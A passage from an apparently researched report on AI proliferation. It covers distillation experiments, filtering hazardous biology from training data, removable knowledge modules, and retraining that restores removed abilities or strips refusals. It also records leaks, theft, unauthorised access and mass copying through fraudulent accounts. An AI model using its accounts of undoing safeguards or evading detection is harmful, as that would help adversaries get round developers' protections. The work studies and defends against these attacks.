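| 60 (top of Scher's range) | $26 million | $1.7 million | 1.1 years |

Open models typically catch up after four months, when the training run still costs tens of millions of dollars in every row of the table. The first followers therefore need to be large companies or governments. After a year, the estimates differ enough to lead to different policies. Most criminal groups still couldn't afford a dangerous capability at $16.7 million, but a successful one could at $1.7 million, if it could also find the chips and the engineers.

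The same data can easily give very different estimates of how fast the computing power needed to train a comparable model falls. Epoch AI's tables list the estimated computing power used to train many of the models. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from April 2024, scored about the same as the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and took a ninth of the computing power to train, which suggests a ninefold fall in ten months. Google's Gemma 2 9B, released about two months after Mixtral, scored slightly lower than GPT-4 and took about a forty-ninth, which suggests a 49-fold fall in a year.

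Gemma 2 9B took little computing power to train, partly because Google used a larger model as its teacher, and the figure for computing power leaves the teacher out. A developer without a teacher would have needed more. If many of the models in the data that took the least computing power learned from models that took more, an estimate based on them will overstate how fast a follower starting from nothing can catch up. The estimate may still be about right for a follower who can buy answers from a closed model.

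Costs can also fall more slowly than computing requirements. The calculation leaves out failed runs, salaries and data, and it assumes that followers know about the improvements. Many of the methods are public at present, but if every developer kept its best ones secret, each follower would have to discover them independently.

Running a capable model is also becoming easier. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year. The best open models can be far too large to run at home, so this lag may be more realistic than four months for a person working alone.

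### Why the true lag may be longer or shorter

Benchmarks can make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because a developer can tune a model to score well on public tests without making it equally good at unfamiliar work. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index in November 2026 so that developers could not train on most of the questions. On the new version, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware, though part of that gap comes from newly added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

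Distillation can give a follower real abilities, so a lag that includes it may correctly measure how soon others catch up under present conditions. But the lag would change if closed developers stopped selling access or found a way to prevent mass copying of their models' answers. A completely withheld model would probably stay unmatched for longer than the public figures suggest, at least if its developer's competitors depend on copying.

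The figures can also understate the lag, because they count from a leading model's public release, and its developer may have had it for months. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model matches it in August, the public lag is four months but the true lag is seven. Both Raschka and Epoch AI mention this limitation. It matters more when leading companies withhold their best models for safety reasons, because public scores then fall further behind what the companies have.

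Followers can also have unreleased models, and a government laboratory might never publish its models. The public lag then overstates how long the most capable adversaries have to wait, though it may still be a fair estimate for everyone who depends on downloaded models.

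## Experiments: taking knowledge out of closed models and leaving it out of open ones

Copying from closed models may be one reason open models catch up within months. Researchers can test part of this explanation by training a small model on a larger one's answers and measuring how much its scores improve. They have also tested whether a developer could leave dangerous knowledge out of the weights it publishes, so that anyone could download a useful model that gives little help with weapons.

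### How distillation transfers ability

A language model writes one token at a time. For each one, it calculates the probability of every possible token, then picks one. Suppose a model describing a photograph gives "lynx" a probability of 60% and "cat" 30%. A student model trained on these probabilities learns that the two animals look alike, but one trained only on the finished text gets just the word "lynx".

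Distillation originally used the original model's output probabilities. Most companies that sell access to leading models don't reveal these, so a copier has to work from the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss of the information in the probabilities, called "dark knowledge", as the main drawback of copying through a company's interface. The advantage is that the method is simple and works with any model that answers questions.

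*SODA* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The copier starts with a student that already has general language ability, sends the teacher a set of prompts and stores its responses. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make the stored responses more probable, by reducing this quantity:

loss = −Σ log p(y | x)

Here x is a prompt, y is the teacher's response, and p is the probability that the student would give that response. An example adds 4.6 to the loss when p is 1%, but only 0.7 once p has risen to 50%. The same weights produce all of the student's answers, so changes that help with one algebra problem often help with similar problems that the teacher never answered.

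Distillation can use a small number of examples. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment with 4,000 responses from each teacher model. The researchers trained only a small set of weights added to the student and left its original weights unchanged. The student received none of the teacher's weights, probabilities or training data. In 2024 researchers recovered a small part of a production model's weights through its interface, but experiments since then have mostly copied what a model can do.

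### What the students gained

*The Distillation Game* (2026) measures how much a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, learned from three commercial models' worked solutions to mathematics problems. The two tests were GSM8K, which has primary-school word problems, and MATH, which has competition problems. For comparison, the researchers also trained Llama on questions and final answers without the working.

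| What the student trained on | Score on GSM8K | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

On the primary-school problems, nearly all of the gain came from the teachers' working. On the competition problems, the final answers alone accounted for 67% to 92% of the gain, depending on the teacher, and even the best student still got about five in six problems wrong. The starting scores may be very low partly because a model with no training in answering questions doesn't give its answer in the expected form, which it could learn to do from any competent teacher.

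A capable student model may need fewer examples. *s1* (2025) built a training set of 1,000 reasoning examples from an initial 59,000. The first version used reasoning from Google's Gemini. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the next version, s1.1, used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. If an open model can replace a closed one as the teacher, a developer that locks down its own model delays copiers only until they find another source.

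Copying was also only one part of s1's method. *It's Not That Simple* (2025) separates the training on copied reasoning from two methods of controlling how long the model reasons: cutting it off at a limit, or adding the word "Wait" when it would otherwise stop. The student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was already competent before this training. A good score for s1 therefore doesn't measure how much a thousand examples can teach.

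*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) estimates that its complete process costs about $1,500 in API fees. Other models write marking schemes and use them to grade the student model's own attempts. On a set of competition problems, the student matched the best score of a rival method, LOPD, with 1,600 samples instead of 15,400, and in 5.5 hours instead of 34.4.

The $1,500 is very little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to develop, but it could not buy a leading model's full range of abilities. It excludes the cost of the student's original training, and the tests covered only mathematics. In the comparison of speed, the teacher was itself an open model with 30 billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion.

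Some abilities can pass from one model to another without any training. In *D-Skill* (2026), software compares how a teacher model and a student model handled the same tasks, then writes instructions for the student to follow. On a test of spreadsheet work, the instructions closed 84% of the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and the student cost about an eighth as much to use as the teacher. Because the method doesn't change the student's weights, it also works when the student is a closed model on someone else's servers.

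A teacher's text can also be too unfamiliar for a student to learn from easily. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) studies small models that carry out tasks on websites. It finds that people who copy a closed teacher using only its text face a "perplexity premium", where perplexity measures how unlikely a model finds a piece of text. A student could avoid this by learning from its own successes, but one with 4 billion parameters typically has too few of them on realistic web tasks. The paper instead keeps the strong teacher but makes its lessons closer to the student's own style and to situations the student actually encounters.

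In an Anthropic statement from July 2026, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the leading American models but cannot make them equal. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how governments treat distillation. These experiments don't establish whether Amodei is right, because the student models were mostly small and learned narrow tasks. A large developer could combine copied answers with its own data and further training, and the resulting model might depend more on that data and training than on the teacher.

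### Making answers less useful to copiers

The simplest defence is to hide the teacher's reasoning. *The Distillation Game* compares students trained on full reasoning, on summaries of it, and on answers alone. Students learned less from summaries than from full reasoning but still showed a real improvement, and they generally learned even less from answers alone. Showing customers only summaries therefore makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it.

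This defence also prevents ordinary users from checking the work. An accountant who gets a wrong total, for instance, can't see which step went wrong. The defence protects some abilities better than others. A maths answer may be a single number, but when a customer asks for a computer program, the answer is the program itself, which contains most of what a student needs to learn.

Developers could also change how a model selects words, so that its answers read normally but make poor training material. A model's default wording is usually its best, so changing it can make answers worse for all customers, although few of them are copying the model. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a defence of this kind that aims to avoid the loss in quality.

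Much distillation is legitimate research, and a defence against it would hinder that research even if it left the quality of the answers intact. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* calls such work "academically productive" and lists several projects, many of them in mathematics, that trained small open models on reasoning from leading ones. It also points out that anyone with access could use the same methods to copy a substantial part of a model's ability. A developer could make exceptions for approved researchers, but it would then have to decide who qualifies, which the flu board could not do.

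### Filtering the training data

Hiding a closed model's reasoning doesn't help developers who want to publish their models' weights. Users who have the weights can also undo any training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, so it may be safer if the model never learns the dangerous material.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in their training data and safeguards. The researchers wanted to remove knowledge related to biological weapons while keeping everything else, including ordinary biology.

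The researchers first searched every document for technical terms from a list compiled by another language model. They kept the documents that contained fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total. In the stricter version, they removed all the others. In the milder version, for the final stage of training only, they ran the others through a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. This reduced the share removed in that stage from 9.4% to 5%. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

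O'Brien and colleagues measured the missing knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that are harmless but cover subjects close to weapons work. Always picking the longest of the four options scores 46% on this test, while random guessing would score 25%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model doesn't see the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably fall.

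Next, the researchers trained the models on the missing subject to see whether the knowledge would come back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. Training on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly disabled it but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

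These 300 million tokens are only about 0.06% of the models' original training data, and the additional training took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is little training in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power. WMDP and its accompanying training text cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection might need rarer expertise. The need for such data would deter a lone amateur, but probably not a state weapons programme.

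Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 biology questions, each based on the abstract of a research paper, then gave the models each question along with the passage that contained its answer. The filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, so it complements filtering. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both trained a model further and supplied the information.

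A person with the right passage could read it without a model, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the model would then add little. This is convincing when the answer is in one paragraph, but less so when somebody has to find and combine many sources, because a capable model could save them a lot of time.

The same weakness could be useful for hosted models. A company could leave the dangerous knowledge out of the weights, keep it in a separate library, and give the model access to it only when serving trusted users. Someone who stole the weights would not get the library.

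O'Brien and colleagues also tried training the models on false information about the subject, hoping to make the missing facts harder to learn. This didn't work well and often improved the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models learned how to guess even from false biology.

Filtering also doesn't work equally well for everything a developer might want to remove. Models that never trained on abusive text do not reliably avoid producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can produce offensive text without knowing precise facts, whereas it can learn technical knowledge only from the few documents that contain it.

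### A biological model that relearned some of what it missed

Evo 2 works with DNA sequences rather than ordinary language. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. They reported the model's poor predictions about these viruses as evidence that the precaution had worked.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether the model stayed that way. They gave the 7-billion-parameter version a modest amount of further training on the missing kind of data. It soon got better at modelling both the sequences it had trained on and those of closely related species that the researchers had held back. The improvement carried over much less well to more distant relatives, and in one of two such tests it was not significant.

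The model also became better at predicting the effects of mutations. Its average score rose from 0.03 to 0.16, where 0 means no relationship with laboratory measurements and 1 means a perfect ranking. This was close to the score of a comparable protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. Some of the information was apparently already in Evo 2, because the researchers found signs of it in the model's internal activity before they trained it further.

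A score of 0.16 is still low. Wei and colleagues write that their results do not show a real-world threat, and that filtering is not completely ineffective. They tested only one model, and all their data on how dangerous a virus is came from influenza A. But the study does show that a model's poor performance on the day of release is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

The apparent contradiction with *Deep Ignorance* may come from differences in what the two studies removed and tested. A fact about laboratory technique may appear in only a few documents, so removing them removes the fact. DNA sequences follow general patterns, and a model can learn many of these from the organisms that remain in its training data. *Deep Ignorance* tested answers to written questions, while the other study tested predictions of the effects of mutations. Filtering may therefore work better for facts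 than for skills that a model can partly work out from related material.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that they trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They wanted to simulate a skilled adversary able to spend at least a million dollars on computing but unable to build a similar model from scratch.

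They compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. A model reaches that level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Retraining substantially improved gpt-oss's scores on many biology tests, partly because the model had stopped refusing to answer. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored lower on the others. On tests from SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average.

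The additional training hardly improved the model's hacking. Both before and after it, the model failed every task in a set of simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints, though o3 failed them too. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general problems, such as poor use of time and tools, rather than a lack of security knowledge. This part of the result is out of date because open models have improved a great deal since then. GLM-5.3, for example, has produced working Firefox exploits.

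OpenAI's decision depended largely on marginal risk. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the best open model at biology, but on most tests another open model already scored about as well as the ordinary version. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to biological risk without greatly advancing what was possible. They had not retrained the rival models in the same way, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become and overestimated how much risk gpt-oss would add.

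Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that each new model raises the level against which a company judges the next, so a series of small steps could lead to a dangerous model without any one release looking reckless. Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning and say developers should also consider absolute risk. Özcan and colleagues also object that OpenAI made the decision without outside oversight. SecureBio's tests gave the company independent evidence, but OpenAI still decided what to do with it.

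The study also provides evidence about filtering. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had removed some hazardous text and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology collections. Its closed model o4-mini had about the same general ability, but its biology data had not been halved. After similar training to stop them refusing, the two models did about equally well on biology. Halving the data had apparently made little difference, which is plausible if the remaining half contained most of the same facts. This is compatible with the results of *Deep Ignorance*, which removed almost every document on the subject.

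### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filters miss some hazardous documents and flag some harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but that 56% of what it flagged was harmless. A looser filter would keep more useful science but let more dangerous material through.

Shilov and colleagues tried a different approach, in which the model learns the dangerous subject but stores it in a part the developer can remove. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and reserved a small share of its weights for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only those weights, which the researchers set to zero after training.

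This works even when some of the labels are wrong. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in biology, an unlabelled biology article also mostly changes those weights. In a separate experiment with children's stories in English and Spanish, the researchers used the method to remove Spanish from a model. It worked better than filtering whenever some of the Spanish stories had no label.

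Shilov and colleagues measured how durable the removal was by counting how much biology text the model needed to match an ordinary model at biology. It needed 92 million tokens, the same as a model trained on strictly filtered data, which also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A model that had learned biology normally and then gone through a standard "unlearning" procedure needed only 13 million. The model with reserved weights kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered one. However, it learned general knowledge about 6% less efficiently.

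Amodei's July statement mentions later work on this idea as a promising way to make open models safer. In that work, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, from the company AE Studio and Anthropic among others, added a separate module for each sensitive subject. In their main experiment, a model with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The output of each modified layer is:

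output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + … + m₄ × module₄(h)

Here h is the information entering the layer, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Training on a virology paper always changes the virology module. It also changes the core about half the time, which makes the model better at virology but leaves some of the knowledge outside the module.

One training run produces a model whose four modules can be turned on or off in 16 combinations, whereas filtering would require training a separate model for each combination. A company could turn on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else, or delete it before publishing the weights. If the company hosted the model, it would still have to keep the complete weights secure, because a thief could turn on every module.

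Roland and colleagues score a model on a given kind of text by how much of an ordinary model's training it would take to predict that text equally well. A score of 0.6 means the model does as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a small test on children's stories, subjects that stayed on scored 0.95 on average, and one that was switched off scored 0.61. With filtering, the scores were 0.96 and 0.65.

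A model can score 0.61 on a subject it doesn't know. Small models spend much of their training learning how language works in general, which lets them predict text on unfamiliar subjects fairly well. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the larger ones fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects, while staying close to them on the rest.

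The modules most clearly outperformed filtering when half of the training data had no labels. The ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering, because the filter left in all the unlabelled dangerous text. A company with billions of documents will certainly mislabel some of them, though it would hope to miss far fewer than half.

Nobody has shown that this works in a finished product. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text but did not test whether the models could do dangerous tasks. They don't know whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would strengthen or weaken the separation. Some abilities may also be impossible to separate, since repairing a flaw in a program often takes the same knowledge as exploiting it.

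### Larger budgets and larger models

The experiments differ greatly in how hard the researchers tried to overcome the safeguards.

| Study | Largest model, in parameters | Effort to add or restore the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Up to about 92 million tokens |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | About 0.5 million tokens |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | About 300 million tokens |
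| Wallace and colleagues | About 120 billion | Assumed budget of at least $1 million |

Roland and colleagues say their half a million tokens represent a limited adversary, and they expect that a better-equipped one could partly restore even filtered models' abilities. OpenAI assumed a much richer adversary but excluded anyone who could train a comparable model alone. That exclusion is reasonable for estimating marginal risk, since such an actor gains little from the release, but it also means that none of these studies shows how a filtered model would hold up against a government with its own experts, private data and several years to work.

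*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that developers state in advance which attackers they are testing against. It describes attackers by six attributes, including prior knowledge of the subject, money and available time. If a developer reports only that its model "resisted tampering", readers can't tell whether it would resist a well-funded laboratory or only a student with a free weekend. The paper cites David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who told Canadian legislators in 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

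The effects in much larger models are also hard to predict. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues' results suggest that removal becomes more effective as models grow. Shilov and colleagues found that less knowledge leaked from the reserved weights in larger models, though the largest model in that test had only 64 million parameters. But larger models learn more from each example, so a few documents that slip past the filter could matter more. A model that reasons well might also work out some of the missing knowledge from the science that remains.

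The most direct test would be to train a leading model twice, with and without the dangerous text, and then spend heavily on trying to restore the missing knowledge to the filtered version. Only a few companies could afford this. Several of them say they filter their training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, as of August 2025 none had given precise details of what they removed, how they removed it or how they checked that the filtering had worked.

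## Incident records: theft, leaks and mass copying of model outputs

AI developers have lost control of models and information they intended to restrict. Recipients have leaked weights, employees have copied trade secrets, outsiders have gained access to a restricted model, and competitors have allegedly used fake accounts to collect millions of a model's answers. A jury has weighed the evidence in one of these cases. In most of the others, the public has to rely on the affected company or on journalists' anonymous sources.

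### Leaked weights

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights under a licence that forbade commercial use. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and anyone could then download them without applying. The evidence for this leak is unusually good because the leaked files were public and approved researchers could compare them with their own copies.

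Within about ten days of the leak, a volunteer published software that ran the smaller versions on an ordinary laptop. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them. In July Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. LLaMA was far weaker than today's models, so its leak shows how quickly weights can spread but not how much damage a more dangerous model would do.

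In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model from the French company Mistral to Hugging Face under the name "miqu". People noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

Meta and Mistral both gave files to people they trusted, and one person in each group was enough to make the files public. Neither leak seems to have required a break-in. A contract allows the developer to sue the leaker, if it can identify them, but the leaked copies remain available.

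### Employees who took secrets

In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking AI trade secrets and passing them to two companies in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Ding had begun uploading files to a personal account in May 2022, including descriptions of Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Google discovered the extent of the copying only around the end of 2023, after it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

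The case is better documented than any other here, because prosecutors had to produce the files and the defence could challenge them. It also shows that detection can be slow, since Ding had been uploading files over Google's own network for about a year and a half before the company realised how much he had taken. But the verdict does not establish that the files helped anyone build a better system. They described methods and equipment rather than a finished model, so a recipient would still have needed the chips and the engineers.

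Engineers may also carry secrets to a competitor in the same city. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A civil claim by a former employer is much weaker evidence than a conviction.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model the same day, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They were able to use the model but did not obtain its weights.

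Fortune (2026) reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group apparently still had access when Bloomberg published its report on 21 April, two weeks after first getting in.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloomberg's source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration, which are fairly strong evidence that the access was real. The source also claimed that the group had not used the model for hacking, which is harder to check. Anthropic said it was investigating, and The Next Web reports that the company had found no evidence of access beyond the contractor's systems.

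Hosted access limited the damage because Anthropic could close the route once it knew about it. But a defender-first window depends on adversaries needing time to find a substitute, and this case casts doubt on that because a few strangers needed less than a day.

Every organisation in such a programme also has its own staff and contractors. If each of 50 organisations had an independent 2% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A developer can lower this risk by admitting fewer organisations, but then it protects fewer.

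### Copying through fake accounts

In distillation, the copier asks a model questions and keeps the answers, so no break-in is needed. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek were taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's interface. Google later described similar attempts against Gemini.

Anthropic reported on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, that three Chinese developers had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with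 unrelated customers' requests.

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic therefore looked for patterns across accounts. One request for a careful data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data. Some of the prompts attributed to DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step. Others asked for inoffensive replies to questions about Chinese dissidents and party leaders, probably to train a model to avoid those subjects.

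Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and matched data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

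The claims are specific, but the public cannot check them without the account records. None of the three developers had responded when TechInformed reported the accusations.

The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much ability a copier gained. DeepSeek's share was under 1% of the total, but its 150,000 answers were nearly 40 times as many as researchers have used to train a student model in a small experiment. A developer that chooses its questions well could gain more from 150,000 answers than a careless one would from millions.

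### The accusations against Alibaba

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about what it called the largest distillation attack on the company so far. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported the letter's contents on 24 June. Anthropic alleged that operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models, used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers about programming and long, multi-step tasks. It attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to these operators.

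Reports of Alibaba's reply conflict. Kumari, in *Anthropic-Alibaba dispute puts AI distillation under spotlight*, writes that the company denied wrongdoing. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of biggest Claude cloning attempt, seeks tougher US action* says Alibaba had not publicly responded to the distillation accusation, and describes a denial in a separate dispute over a US blacklist of companies with alleged military links. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, write that the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times asked Alibaba for comment and received none before publication. The denial Kumari reports may therefore have been about the blacklist.

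In September Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives figures for five of them. The periods differ in length, so the last column shows each total as a daily average.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude (at least) | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
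| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The figures in the June letter work out to about 640,000 exchanges a day for Alibaba. If they included everything up to 5 June, the September total leaves at least 122 million exchanges for the following eight weeks, or about 2.2 million a day. Either the daily rate of copying more than tripled after Anthropic complained, or Anthropic got better at recognising copying and found older traffic it had missed.

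Some of the exchanges may not have been distillation. An Alibaba engineer who used Claude through a reseller to write ordinary software would have broken Anthropic's rules without training a model. Anthropic says the traffic it identified in February looked clearly different from normal use. Outsiders cannot tell how many exchanges Anthropic misclassified, or how many answers the developers used for training.

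The US government has made similar accusations. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.AI (the name Zhipu now uses) had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound." Intelligence agencies can obtain evidence that a company can't, but the US government isn't neutral, since it is also restricting China's access to chips.

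On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot AI of distilling its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, found related activity among more than 15,000 users, and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. Moonshot had previously denied developing its models through distillation, according to *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (International Business Times UK).

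Anonymous sources later claimed that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. They said the two companies had turned to OpenAI because Anthropic had tightened its defences. If so, a developer that protects its own model may only shift the copying to a competitor's. Nobody outside the companies has published records that would confirm the sources' claims.

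### Ordinary practice or theft

Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and leading developers routinely train small, cheap models on the answers of their own large ones. Anthropic objects to competitors who distil its models secretly and without permission. Tian Feng, a former dean of an industry research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, told the Global Times that the accusations were meant to hold back China's progress and "kick away the ladder."

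Some Chinese researchers have described the practice openly. Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for a November 2026 article, which The Straits Times published as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. In another, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

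This is the most independent evidence on distillation, because it comes from people who say they did it. It shows that Chinese developers train on American models' answers and consider the practice normal enough to publish, but not that they ran networks of fake accounts. The Shanghai researchers also warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

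American companies also disagree with one another. An open letter in July 2026 treated distillation as a standard technique and called for policymakers to act only against direct misappropriation, according to Hindustan Times. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia signed it. OpenAI signed later, about two months before it accused Moonshot. These positions are compatible if the offence is using false identities to get round a ban, rather than learning from another model's answers.

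Anthropic's opponents can also point to its own conduct. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that music publishers are suing the company for allegedly training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, and that Anthropic argues this was fair use. The cases differ, since a published song is not a service with terms of use, but in both a developer trained a model on material whose owner objected.

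The law favours the copiers for now. Reuters describes distillation as not illegal, and the accusations mostly concern breaches of contract. American export controls don't help developers either, because sending questions to a model does not count as exporting it, according to Kevin Wolf, a former US export official, in Osmonbekov (2026), *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would extend the controls to some cloud uses of American technology, but in June it was still in committee.

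US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions against companies whose copying amounts to theft. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted in May that the government's plans would frighten Chinese developers, and the figures for the following months support him. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators told American officials that distillation was a standard technique. The regulators said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitment.

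The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data. Settling this would require comparing models trained with and without the copied answers, not just counting exchanges, and only the accused companies could make that comparison.

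### Thefts missing from the record

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft. These cases came to light because someone posted the weights publicly, an employer investigated an engineer, a source spoke to a journalist, or a company recognised a pattern in its traffic. A government could steal a model's weights and use them quietly without any of these things happening, so the absence of such a theft from these cases is weak evidence that none has occurred.

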